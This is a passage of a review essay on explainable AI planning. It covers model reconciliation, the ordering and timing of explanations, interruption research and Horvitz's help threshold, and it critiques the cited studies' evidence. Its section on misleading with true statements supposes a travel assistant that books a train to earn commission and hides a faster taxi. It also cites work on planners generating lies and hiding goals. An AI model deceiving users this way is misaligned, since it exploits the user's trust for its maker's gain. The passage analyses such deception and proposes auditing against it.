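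Even a complete explanation can fail when the person learns something else. The paper's example is Fetch, a mobile robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before driving. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Someone who knows none of this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, and wonders why it tucks in its arm. Telling them that driving requires a tucked arm is a complete explanation.

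But suppose the person later finds out that driving also requires a lowered torso. They don't know that tucking the arm lowers it, so they think the robot has skipped a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further correction from the agent's model can undo it. For Fetch, the shortest monotonic explanation is that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. It doesn't include the original explanation. In the block problems, monotonic explanations took between 5 and 18 minutes to find, while minimally complete ones took about two minutes at most.

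### What people did with the explanations

A year later, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reported the first tests with people, which simulated a search of a damaged building. The robot is inside with an up-to-date map, and its commander is outside with an old one showing some paths that rubble has since blocked.

In one experiment, participants played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's map. Twelve participants had to show that each plan was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between their own map and the teammate's. Ten others also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete, meaning they gave no more corrections than were needed to show this.

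*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls model reconciliation a "natural and effective" way to explain plans, based on this research. The map-marking experiment shows which corrections people choose, but it is weak evidence that the method is natural, because the researchers had told participants to explain by correcting maps. Participants were more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some compared the plan's cost with an alternative's, which a list of corrections leaves the listener to work out.

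In the other experiment, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged correctly. This held even on maps where the explanation was a plan patch that couldn't prove the plan was best, which suggests that people reasoned from the explanations instead of treating any explanation as reassurance. But every plan was workable and every correction was true, so the results don't show whether people would notice an unworkable plan or a misleading explanation.

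The experiment also suggests how much less efficient a robot's plans become when it acts as expected. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Explicable plans needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16. Compromise plans, which were partly adapted to the commander's expectations, had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. These averages come from partly different maps, so the comparison is rough, but explaining seems worthwhile when the person has time to listen.

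Even when the plan was explicable, meaning that it was already the best one on the participants' own map, they asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of checking a route. A person may therefore not recognise a plan as a good one even when it conforms to their model.

### Guessing what the person believes

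The search needs the human's model as an input, and the 2017 paper assumes that the agent has it, written in the same planning language as the agent's own model. Robots that only have to move can often rely on people expecting a straight path, but there is no such default for errands. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot has the human's model, because telling a robot everything one believes is a lot of work.

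An agent can sometimes explain its plan with only a partial guess at what the person believes. Sreedharan and colleagues describe models in which some features are marked as possible, so a model with k uncertain features represents 2ᵏ candidate models. The agent can then look for one explanation that works for all of them. If the travel assistant doesn't know whether the person has heard that the bridge is closed, it can mention the closure anyway. This tells the person what they need to know if they hadn't heard, and does little harm if they had. The approach would be less attractive with forty uncertain facts, because the person would have to listen to a lot they already knew.

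Another approach is to wait for the person to ask a question. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a question such as "why not the taxi?" as a constraint that the person adds to the problem. The planner finds the best plan that uses a taxi, which arrives at 10:20, and compares it with the train. The planner needs no information about the person's belief that the bridge was open. However, someone who still believes this may conclude that the planner is wrong about taxis, and would then still need the correction. The method also doesn't help people who rebook the taxi without asking, so it can't meet the demand of Zhang's group by itself.

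Language models make it easier to guess a person's beliefs from what they say. In the 2026 work on assistive robots, a language model receives the user's query and the robot's records of objects and surroundings, then predicts how the user's model differs from the robot's, so the robot needs no explicit model of the user. The robot can also correct beliefs that don't affect which plan is best, such as a mistaken belief about the current state of the room. If the travel assistant's user complains that the taxi takes only half an hour, a language model could infer that they think the bridge is open.

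This approach gives up the proof that the correction closes the gap. An agent might recover that proof by having the language model guess the person's beliefs, then using a planner to check that the plan is the best one under the corrected beliefs. The check would still depend on the guess, but it would catch irrelevant corrections.

The agent and the person also need a shared vocabulary, which is a problem for agents with learned models. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest training a classifier for each concept the user names, then using these concepts to build a simplified model of how the agent behaves near the decision in question. The agent uses this model to explain its decision. Because the simplification limits the explanation's accuracy, they also calculate how much confidence to place in the explanation.

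### How good a planner the listener has to be

The 2017 definitions assume that the person plans as well as the agent does. This is harmless when there are three ways to travel, but with twenty connecting services, a person could know every timetable and still not see that the assistant had found the best route. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that most research in this area assumes people are perfectly rational. One remedy they describe is to show the person an example, such as a plan that uses the connection the person had in mind and arrives later. This is easy to follow, though it proves only that one alternative is worse.

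Requiring an agent to find the best plan can also be too demanding. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* questions whether explanations need optimal plans. It deals with systems that combine continuous changes, such as a draining battery, with discrete ones, such as a switch turning on or off. Finding the best plan for these systems is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case.

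A plan only has to reach the goal to be a solution. At 8:50, the person would just need to see that the train arrives before 10:00 and the taxi doesn't. The evening before, when both would have arrived on time, the assistant could defend its choice only by comparing costs. How much an explanation has to show therefore depends on the alternatives the person has in mind.

The number of corrections is also a crude measure of how easy an explanation is to use. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that a problem can have several minimal explanations, which users value differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

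### Bad plans that people accept

A person can mistake a bad plan for a solution or reject a good one. If the assistant had kept the taxi, the person would have been satisfied until they reached the river. If they are on crutches and the station has no lift, they may accept the train because the assistant has told them about the bridge, then discover the stairs on arrival. The gap is 0 in both models because neither includes the lift. Someone who distrusts the railway may reject the train even when it is a good plan.

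The formal definition is part of the problem because it requires corrections to agree with the agent's model, which may be wrong. If the traffic service was wrong about the bridge, the assistant will pass the mistake on, and the person will have more confidence in the wrong plan than before. Zhang's group notes that an explanation may lead someone to report an error in the agent's model. This is useful, but it can happen only if the agent mentions the point and the person knows better. Short explanations give people fewer chances to spot a mistake.

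The agent's model also includes its goal, which creates a larger gap between the formal definition and the demand. Suppose the assistant says, truthfully, that it chooses whichever ticket earns its maker the most commission. This corrects the person's model of the assistant, so buying the train ticket now makes sense as something the assistant would do. The explanation is complete by the 2017 definition, but it gives the person no reason to think the ticket will get them to their meeting. Making a plan understandable as the agent's plan is enough to meet the demand only if the agent and the person want the same thing.

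In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that either side starts with the right model. The person and the robot talk through a language model, and each can correct the other. A conversation starts when the person interrupts or does something the robot didn't expect. In the travel example, the person could respond to the news about the bridge by saying they are on crutches. The assistant would add this to its model, find that the plan to take the train no longer works, and look for a route without stairs.

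This is a better way to pursue the goal of Zhang's group. If a person doesn't see a plan as a solution, the agent should consider both that the person may lack information and that the plan may not solve the problem.

### Misleading people with true statements

Mueller and colleagues accept that explanations are partly meant to persuade, but hold that they should do so only by helping people understand. Model reconciliation can persuade a person without helping them understand, even when every statement in the explanation is true.

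Suppose a new road has cut the detour from 75 minutes to 35, and the assistant knows this but the person doesn't. To earn its commission, the assistant buys the train ticket and truthfully reports that the bridge has closed. The person still thinks the detour takes 75 minutes and concludes that the train is best, so the gap in their corrected model is 0. In the assistant's own model, the taxi is 8 minutes faster than the 43-minute train.

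Chakraborti and colleagues exclude this case by considering only plans that are best in the agent's own model. But the person can't see that model, so they can't tell whether a plan meets this condition. Requiring a monotonic explanation would help. Such an explanation still works after the agent discloses everything else it knows, and the train has none, because full disclosure would reveal the faster taxi. Auditors with access to the agent's model could test whether an explanation meets this requirement.

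An explanation can leave things out without misleading. Chakraborti and colleagues compare minimal explanations to doctors telling patients less than they tell other doctors, and to schools teaching Newton's physics before Einstein's. An omission misleads if the missing information would change the listener's conclusion about the plan, as the new road would but the train's exact travel time wouldn't.

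The same methods can also be used to deceive. The 2017 paper notes that a planner can generate lies if its corrections no longer have to agree with the agent's model. Sreedharan and colleagues devote a chapter to lies and to hiding an agent's goals, and argue that some lies could benefit a team of humans and robots. In one of their examples, a truck has to deliver two packages and can collect them from two factories that have two packages each. A friendly observer can tell which factory a package came from, but a rival can't. If the truck loads both packages from the same factory, the friendly observer knows which ones it is carrying, while the rival can't rule out any pair.

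Zhang and Zakershahrak assume that the explainer wants to be understood, and mention only in a footnote that an explainer might deliberately create a gap in the listener's knowledge. That assumption is fair for a rescue robot working with its own team, but much less safe for a commercial assistant whose maker profits more from some plans than from others.

### Whether reconciliation explains or justifies

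Chakraborti and colleagues (2018) contrast reconciliation with older methods that described how a planner reached its decision. They see reconciliation as explaining *why* the agent made a decision, in terms of the knowledge behind it, whichever algorithm the agent used.

Reconciliation is closer to justification because it doesn't depend on the algorithm. It shows that no better plan exists in the corrected model, given a goal and a way of measuring cost, but not how the agent found the plan. Even an assistant whose only goal is its commission could reconcile the two models by truthfully reporting that the bridge has closed.

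Reconciliation also explains the decision when the agent chose the plan *because* it was the best in its model. A planner that always finds the best plan in its model meets this condition, and Johnson's method of rerunning decisions could confirm this. But if a language model suggests the train for some unknown reason and a separate program later shows that the train was best, reconciliation justifies the choice without explaining why the language model suggested it.

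It can also leave out the real reason for a decision. If the person already knows that the bridge has closed, the gap is 0 and there is nothing to correct. But they might still ask why the assistant cancelled the taxi, perhaps to check that it knew about the bridge and didn't just get lucky. To answer, the assistant needs the kind of record that Langley and colleagues called for. It can take its reasons from the entry it made at 8:50 and use its estimate of what the person believes to decide which to mention first.

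## The order and timing of explanations

After choosing which facts to give, the assistant must still decide when to give them and in what order. Model reconciliation doesn't specify either, and it assumes that a person who has received all the corrections sees what follows from them.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Narayanan and colleagues in which longer explanations with more separate ideas slowed the 100 participants down and left them less satisfied. Some people hardly read explanations at all. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants failed an attention check placed inside the explanation. The researchers suspect that people who have no reason to question an AI's suggestion aren't very interested in where it came from.

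Putting an explanation in the right order is also difficult, as Zhang and Zakershahrak illustrate with a conversation between two friends. Amy suggests a trip to the outlet shops, but Monica wants to go to the park. Monica replies that her car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and only then that it's a holiday and the shops are closed. All of this is true and relevant, since the car and the weather also make the park more attractive. But Amy has spent the conversation looking forward to the shops. If Monica had mentioned the holiday first, Amy would have heard the other two facts as reasons to go to the park.

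### One explanation in two orders

Suppose that on another morning the person can take a taxi (25 minutes), a train (40) or a bus (50). The bridge on the taxi's route has closed and the trains are suspended, but the person knows neither fact. The assistant has booked the bus, which crosses the river elsewhere. It needs both facts to explain this, because with only one of them the person would still prefer the taxi or the train. It can give them in either order:

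| Order | Best plan at first | After one fact | After both facts | Changes of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, then trains | Taxi, 25 | Train, 40 | Bus, 50 | 2 |
| Trains, then bridge | Taxi, 25 | Taxi, 25 | Bus, 50 | 1 |

If the person hears about the bridge first, they start planning a train journey and then have to give it up. If they hear about the trains first, they change their plan only once, though they may wonder why the assistant is talking about trains when they wanted a taxi.

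Fewer changes of plan may not mean less effort. Zhang and Zakershahrak proposed measuring the effort of each step by the change in the best plan's cost, or by the number of edits that turn the old plan into the new one. They also tried squaring each measure to penalise big jumps. In the travel example, these measures give different results. The changes in cost add up to 25 minutes whether the explanation starts with the bridge (15 + 10) or the trains (0 + 25). Squaring them gives a lower total for starting with the bridge (325 against 625), but starting with the trains takes fewer edits. Amy swaps the shops for the park once in either order, so the number of edits is the same, but by the costs in the paper, the changes add up to 12 in Monica's order and 6 if the holiday comes first.

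In 2019, Zhang and Zakershahrak ran only computer tests, on standard planning problems about a planetary rover. They compared explanations chosen for their order with explanations chosen only for being short, scoring each by the sum of its squared changes in cost. The ordered explanations had a lower total in 4 of 10 cases on one problem and 2 of 10 on another, and took about five times as long to find. In the other cases the totals were the same, often because the explanation contained only one fact or none.

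### Learning the order from people who explain

Zakershahrak and colleagues replaced the fixed measures with weights learned from people. In their method, called progressive explanation, the listener starts with a model M₀ and each new fact turns the current model into the next one. The effort of a step from M to M′ is a weighted sum:

ρ(M, M′) = θ₁ψ₁(M, M′) + … + θₖψₖ(M, M′)

Each ψ measures one kind of change, and each θ is its weight. Three of the measures apply to any planning task: the edits between the old best plan and the new one, the difference in cost, and an "action distance". The action distance is the total difference in how often each action occurs in the two plans, divided by the length of the longer plan. Other measures are specific to the task, such as where a danger lies on a map relative to those already mentioned. A progressive explanation is a complete explanation ordered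 to minimize the sum of ρ over all steps.

The researchers asked people to explain situations one fact at a time, then used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from what people do to a scoring rule that would make them likely to do it. If ρ(ζ) is the total for an order ζ, the method assigns that order the probability

P(ζ) = exp ρ(ζ) / Σ exp ρ(ζ′)

where the sum runs over all possible orders ζ′. It then picks the weights that make the orders people actually used most probable.

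The paper is inconsistent about whether a good order has a small or a large total. The definition minimises the total, but in the formula above a larger total makes an order more probable, and the program chooses the order with the largest total. This would work if the learned weights were negative, but the reported weights are all positive. Taken literally, a program that gives positive weight to changes of plan would tell the traveller about the bridge first, because that order changes their plan twice. Most likely, a minus sign is missing from the write-up, since a plot of one test case shows the learned order moving towards the final plan more steadily than the other orders. The version Zakershahrak and colleagues published in 2021 contains the same conflict, so nobody could rebuild the method from its equations without guessing.

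### The scavenger hunt and the escape room

The first experiment was a "scavenger hunt" set in an office building after an earthquake. Participants played rescuers who told a trapped person about fires, power cuts and other changes, one at a time. The researchers recruited 122 people and used 93 responses. They trained the program on 66 of these and tested it on the other 27, which came from three new scenarios. The program's order matched the participant's in 23 of the 27 test cases.

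That is a good result, but a program that gives one order per scenario can score this well only if people largely agree with each other. They may have agreed because of what the facts were about. Most people would mention a fire before a computer passcode, regardless of how either affects the escape route. Zakershahrak and colleagues recognised this and designed a second task in which all the facts were of the same kind.

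In the "escape room" task, someone has to cross a damaged nuclear plant in which any of seven locations may be dangerous. The researchers learned the weights from 21 people who explained the dangers. Edits to the plan received a weight of 0.46, action distance 0.44 and cost only 0.04. The researchers concluded that listeners revise their plans during an explanation instead of waiting for the end. The weights fit this idea but don't establish it, because they describe the explainers rather than the listeners. The position of each danger also received weights of 0.35 to 0.41, so participants may partly have been working their way across the map.

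New participants then played the person inside the plant, and this is the more important test. They learned about the dangers in the program's order, in a random order, or by distance from the starting point:

| Order of the facts | Correct plans | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from people | 26 of 27 (96.3%) | 41.93 |
| Random | 41 of 48 (85.4%) | 52.47 |
| By distance | 8 of 12 (66.7%) | 58.35 |

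Zakershahrak and colleagues took these results to confirm that progressive explanations improve performance. For correct plans, the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. If the order made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the learned and random orders would arise about one time in four (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.25). For the learned order and the order by distance, the figure is about one time in forty (p ≈ 0.025), but that comparison includes a group of only 12.

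The unequal group sizes are also a problem. The researchers recruited 163 people for this test but used only 87 responses, excluding anyone who failed a check question or took more than four minutes. People who ran out of time may be the ones who found their explanation hardest to follow, so excluding them could hide the effect under study. The paper doesn't state how many people started in each group, so the direction of the bias is unknown. It's also unclear which order the group of 12 received. The 2020 version describes an order based on distance from the start, while the 2021 version, with identical results, describes an order learned from the task-specific measures alone.

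### Measuring workload

The workload figures come from the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure, people also compare the scales in pairs, choosing which contributed more to their workload, and these choices determine each scale's weight. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a plain average, known as the raw TLX. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) used the raw TLX and found that people who received an agent's explanations reported a significantly lower workload than a control group.

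Zakershahrak and colleagues left out the performance scale and, according to the 2021 version, weighted the others equally. The four scales in their table (mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration) average 47.9 for the learned order, 54.5 for the random one and 59.5 for the order by distance. The ranking is the same as in the published totals, but the learned order's lead over the random one is 6.6 points instead of 10.5. Physical demand, which the table omits, could explain the difference only if its scores were about 18, 44 and 54. Such a wide spread would be odd for an online survey, where the order of the facts shouldn't affect how physically tiring the task is.

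Even a correctly calculated TLX score measures only how hard a task felt. Someone who ignores an explanation may report very little effort, so a low score is a good sign only if the person also understood the plan.

### Explaining in parts while acting

Progressive explanation decides the order of the facts but still delivers them all before the listener has to act. In *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019), Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues had already proposed spreading the explanation over the execution of the plan, which is what "online" means here. The agent gives each part of the explanation when it is about to do something the person wouldn't otherwise expect.

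Suppose the assistant plans to walk to the square, take the bus to the hospital and change to a tram. The person expects to walk to the square and take a taxi from there. The walk needs no explanation because it is in both plans. Before they board the bus, the assistant tells the person about the bridge and the trains. At the hospital, it adds that roadworks have closed the rest of the bus route. This way, the person hears at most two of the three facts at once.

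The method comes in three variants, which differ in how much of the plan has to match the person's expectations at each step:

- *Plan prefix.* Everything the agent has done so far, together with its next action, must match the beginning of the plan the person expects.
- *Next action.* Only the next action has to match. At the bus stop, the assistant checks that the person would now expect to board the bus, and no longer worries about whether the walk made sense.
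- *Any optimal plan.* The agent's actions must match the beginning of *some* best plan in the person's model. If a ferry also took 50 minutes, the assistant wouldn't have to explain why it preferred the bus, because the person has no reason to think the bus is worse.

Splitting an explanation into parts is hard because the parts can depend on each other. A new fact can make an earlier step look like a mistake, as when someone learned that the Fetch robot needs a lowered torso but not that tucking in its arm lowers the torso.

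The test of the method used the planetary rover, which has to empty its storage before collecting a sample and calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Someone who doesn't know these rules will find some of its actions pointless. Participants judged which of the rover's actions were questionable. Of the 150 people recruited, 94 gave valid responses, or about 19 per condition if evenly spread. Accuracy was between 0.852 and 0.872 for the three online variants, 0.804 for a full explanation at the start, and 0.746 for an explanation split up at random.

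The random split is the most informative comparison because it tests whether smaller portions alone help. It did worse than the full explanation, so any advantage of the online variants must come from giving each fact when it is needed. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) supports the idea of giving explanations when people need them. In its kitchen scenarios, the more a robot's action surprised people, the more they wanted an explanation, and they preferred a short one that gave the robot's intention and the relevant circumstances.

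The researchers also counted how many actions participants questioned, and took fewer questioned actions as a sign of greater trust. This doesn't follow, because a person may question fewer actions when they understand the rover better or when they have stopped checking. Two of the actions were deliberate mistakes, and the researchers dropped everyone who missed them. This makes better understanding the more likely reason among those who remained, but it also removed the people who trusted the rover too much, so the study can't show whether online explanations lead more people to do so. The study also had no trust questionnaire.

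Later work sometimes treats the matter as settled. *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction* cites earlier work as showing that complex explanations should come in real time, and that this reduces mental workload. One experiment with 94 usable responses is weak evidence for such a general rule. Explaining in parts also has a drawback that a test of accuracy doesn't measure. If the travel assistant doesn't mention the tram until they reach the hospital, a passenger on crutches who can't climb into it has already lost half an hour. An agent should mention early anything that might make the person reject the whole plan, even if it saves the other details for later.

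### Grouping facts

No independent group appears to have repeated either the escape-room or the rover experiment. The closest thing is a comparison in *Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020), which shares its first author with both papers. It added a third method, hierarchical explanation, which starts with a general fact and goes into detail only where the person still doesn't understand. In the damaged office building, for example, a power cut activates the lock on a door and stops the lift, so a robot that mentions the power cut may not need to mention the lock and the lift separately.

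Participants now played the trapped person and judged the robot's actions. Three of its 36 actions were deliberate mistakes:

| Method | Accuracy | Actions questioned, on average | Explanations per scenario, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 0.944 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Online | 0.866 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Progressive | 0.775 | 7.2 | 9.0 |

This count is easier to interpret than the one in the rover study because the right number of actions to question was three. People who received progressive explanations questioned more than twice that many. If the figures are right, good order helps less than good timing, and both help less than having fewer things to explain. In the travel example, if one storm had closed the bridge and stopped the trains, the assistant could mention only the storm, and the order of the two closures would hardly matter.

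These figures also warrant caution. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama recruited 68 people and used 54 responses, but they report the hierarchical method's accuracy as 51 out of 54. That would leave no responses for the other two methods, so it isn't clear how many people the results for those two come from. They were also comparing a new method with their own earlier ones, on a task they had designed for the comparison.

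### Before or after the action

According to Rosenfeld and Richardson, when an agent should explain an action depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone who has to check that an action is fair or lawful needs the explanation beforehand, while someone who wants to learn from it for future decisions can wait until afterwards. An explanation during the task is most useful when the agent has made a mistake and needs to keep the person's trust.

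Most of the evidence favours explaining early. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) describes an experiment in which an automated car explained its actions seven seconds before acting, one second before, seven seconds after, or not at all. People understood the earlier explanations better. One second may be too short. In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues had 17 people play a game in which a brief cue indicated which colour of coin to collect. The players took 2.58 seconds on average to act on the cue. A real explanation is longer, so a driver would probably need more time.

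*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) also found that people trusted an automated vehicle more, and liked it better, when it explained itself before acting. But it found no difference in workload, which suggests that an early explanation isn't necessarily an easier one. For robots that fail at a task, *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, 2024) compared a system that predicts problems and explains them in advance with one that explains them after they happen. People trusted the first system more and rated its explanations as more understandable and timely.

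Stange and Kopp (2021) found the opposite for behaviour that people dislike. In their preregistered study, *Explaining Before or After Acting?*, a social robot explained an undesirable action either before or after doing it. They expected the early explanation to help, but people found the behaviour less desirable when the robot explained it first. In exploratory analyses, these people were less uncertain about what would happen next, but they also felt less in control and trusted the robot less. One plausible reason is that a warning is useful only if the listener can act on it. A robot that announces an unwelcome action and then does it anyway may seem to be ignoring the listener. The travel assistant could avoid this by explaining at 8:50 why it plans to cancel the taxi and letting the person refuse.

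The measured effect of an explanation also depends on when researchers measure it. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a firefighting game with 38 participants, in which a robot teammate declined to help immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained why, but it recovered better if the robot did. A questionnaire given straight after the refusal would not have shown this benefit.

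For agents built on language models, the best evidence on timing comes from a car simulator. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people a voice assistant that carried out multi-step requests, such as finding an address in an email and planning a charging stop. The assistant either reported its planned steps and results along the way or stayed silent until it had finished. With the reports, people thought the assistant was much faster (an effect size of 1.01, where 0.8 is conventionally large) and trusted it somewhat more (0.38). Their workload was slightly lower (−0.26), although they had more to listen to. These effects held whether or not participants were also driving in the simulator.

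This supports spreading information over the task, but it doesn't directly test online explanation. The reports mostly covered what the assistant was doing and had found, and seldom why it chose one option over another. Part of the benefit may also have come from breaking a long silence in which people could have wondered whether the assistant was still working.

The participants Kirmayr and colleagues interviewed wanted detailed reports at first and shorter ones once the assistant had proved reliable, with the detail returning for unfamiliar or high-stakes requests. Similarly, *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) found in an experiment that people responded better to brief explanations of a robot's failures if they had received fuller ones in earlier rounds, although for failures in carrying objects, the explanation strategy made no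 significant difference to performance. The travel assistant could explain its first cancelled taxi in full, and a month later report only that the bridge has closed again and the train ticket is ready.

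## When help is taken for an interruption

Even a one-line message about the bridge can arrive at a bad moment. Suppose that at 8:50 the person is rewriting the last slide of their talk for the meeting. They have to stop to read the message, and if they can't see why the train is better than the taxi, they have lost their place for nothing.

Zhang's group had this kind of case in mind when they warned that people may take an agent's help for "no more than an interruption". Zhang and Zakershahrak also wrote that earlier designers of intelligent assistants had run into this problem, and that the damage included a loss of trust and of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, what it means and what will happen next. Zakershahrak and colleagues repeated the claim a year later.

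### What the warning rests on

Neither paper names an assistant that failed in this way. Both cite Mica Endsley's *Designing for Situation Awareness*, a book on user-centred design, and Claus Langfred's 2004 article "Too much of a good thing?", whose subtitle refers to the negative effects of *high* trust in self-managing teams.

Endsley's book is a reasonable reference for the importance of situation awareness in design. Langfred's article is an odd choice, because it is about people working with other people and the harm of too much trust, not the loss of it. Evidence that people lose trust or awareness because they treat useful help as an interruption would support the warning better.

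### What an interruption costs

Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025), in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, define a task interruption as temporarily suspending one task to perform another. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* (2023) contrasts this with a distraction, such as a loud conversation nearby, which people only have to ignore. When people are interrupted, they have to deal with something else, remember where they were and intend to go back.

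By this definition, an event is an interruption because of its effect on the person's task, however valuable it is, so the message about the bridge is both help and an interruption. It is merely an interruption if the person gains nothing by stopping, either because the help is useless or because they don't realise it is useful. An explanation can fix only the second problem.

*Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* (2026) reports fairly consistent evidence that interruptions harm the interrupted task. People sometimes forget to return to it. In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) measured how much the timing of interruptions matters. Their 50 participants did short main tasks on a computer, such as adding numbers or answering questions about a text. They also did extra tasks, which were choosing titles for news summaries and deciding whether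 to buy or sell shares. The extra tasks appeared in the middle of a main task for half of the participants and between main tasks for the rest.

Both groups had the same amount of work, but the people interrupted in the middle of a task took 3% to 27% longer and made twice as many errors. They also reported 31% to 106% more annoyance, and their anxiety rose twice as much. Bailey and Konstan concluded that a system could avoid much of the harm by holding a message back for a few seconds. But the interrupting tasks in their study were unrelated to the main ones, and participants had to attend to them at once. Help with the task itself may disrupt people less, and they can often ignore it.

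A gap between two steps isn't always a good moment to interrupt either. Hirsch and colleagues had 48 students make six quick judgements about digits in a fixed order, and sometimes interrupted them just before the second, third or fourth judgement. The interruptions before the third did the most harm. The researchers had expected those before the fourth to do the least, because people would mentally group the six judgements into two sets of three. An assistant that knows much less about its user's task will often have to guess which gaps are good moments to interrupt.

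Of these experiments, the one in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* (2021) comes closest to a loss of situation awareness. Participants kept track of moving dots, and the longer the interruption, the fewer dots they identified correctly afterwards and the longer they took to resume. After a 30-second interruption they averaged 2.53 correct dots, when guessing would have given 2.08. Keeping track of positions is only a small part of situation awareness, but the result shows how quickly people can lose track when the situation changes while they look away.

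### The paperclip and the research behind it

The best-known example of unwelcome help is the Office Assistant, an animated character that Microsoft added to Office in 1997. Most people remember it as a paperclip called Clippy. It grew out of Lumière, a project that Eric Horvitz and others at Microsoft Research started in 1993 to infer users' needs from their actions.

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early study in which people worked on spreadsheet tasks in Excel. An expert in another room watched each person's screen and typed advice, which participants believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but often only after a period of confusion. Bad advice was harmful because people took it seriously. They would try a feature the expert had mentioned, and the expert would conclude that the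 guess about their goal was right and send more advice of the same kind.

With practice, the experts became more cautious. They broke their advice into small steps and began it with a condition, such as "if you are trying to do x". That condition is a very short explanation. It states the expert's guess about the person's goal, so someone with a different goal can dismiss the advice after a few words.

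The Lumière prototype for Excel estimated what the user needed help with and how likely they were to want help at that moment. It used signs such as searching through several menus, undoing an action, or pausing after a burst of activity. If the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold, a small window appeared with a suggestion. If the user ignored it, the window displayed "Sorry for the Bother" and closed. Users could change the threshold with a slider from "bother me less" to "bother me more".

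Office 97 used Lumière's methods to interpret requests for help but not to decide when to offer it. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the program's inferences were available only when the user asked. In *Lumiere Project*, an account on his website, Horvitz writes that the Office team added a relatively simple set of rules that made the character appear with unrequested tips. He and his colleagues had worried that this would distract people.

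Horvitz has an interest in this version of events because it clears his own research of blame. But the 1998 paper already noted that the threshold was missing, three years before Microsoft turned the character off by default. Microsoft (2001) announced that change for Office XP in April 2001, and a product manager explained that the new version was so easy to use that Clippy was "no longer necessary, or useful". ClickZ's *Microsoft Promoting Office XP's Usability With Web Campaign* mentioned the less flattering reason that the paperclip appeared uninvited, often at very inappropriate times, such as when someone was writing to a deadline.

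This is good evidence that the assistant annoyed people, but not that they lost situation awareness, and none of these sources measured trust. It also doesn't show that Lumière's threshold would have made the character succeed, since Microsoft never shipped the two together.

### Horvitz's threshold

Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out a general rule for when a program should act without being asked. His example was LookOut, a program that estimated from each email a user opened how likely they were to want to make an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

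Let p be the probability that the user wants help. There are four possible outcomes, because the program can act or wait, and the user can want help or not. Each has a utility u, a number for how good the outcome is for the user. The expected utilities of acting and waiting are:

EU(act) = p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

EU(wait) = p · u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(wait, unwanted)

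The gain from wanted help, B, is u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). The cost of unwanted help, C, is u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Acting is better than waiting when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the case when

p > C / (C + B)

If unwanted help does 4 units of harm and wanted help does 6 units of good, the threshold is 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4, so the program should act only if it is more than 40% sure that the user wants help. If the user is concentrating on something else, unwanted help might do 14 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 14/(14 + 6), or 0.7.

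An agent may still have reason to offer help when the user is busy. Horvitz notes that a rushed user may lose more when help doesn't arrive, which lowers the threshold for offering it. If the person rewriting their slide is about to miss the meeting, the gain from help might be 56. Even if the loss from unwanted help is 14, the threshold is 14/70, or 0.2.

Asking first usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action would, but it is less useful than doing what they wanted. Suppose an unwanted question has a value of −1 and a welcome one +4, while the values for acting are still −4 and +6. The program should then do nothing if p is below 0.2, ask if it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and act without asking if it is higher.

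The rule depends on numbers that are hard to know. LookOut came with default utilities, which users could change, and it could learn from a user's habits how long to wait before offering help. People took longer to be ready for help after opening a long email than a short one. *Learning and Reasoning About Interruption*, a later paper from Microsoft Research, introduced models that learn from data to estimate the expected cost of interrupting someone.

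The rule also leaves out whether the user will recognise the help. If someone wants to reach a meeting on time but thinks the train is a mistake, they may cancel the ticket and lose the benefit. Zhang's group focuses on this case.

### Unrequested help for programmers

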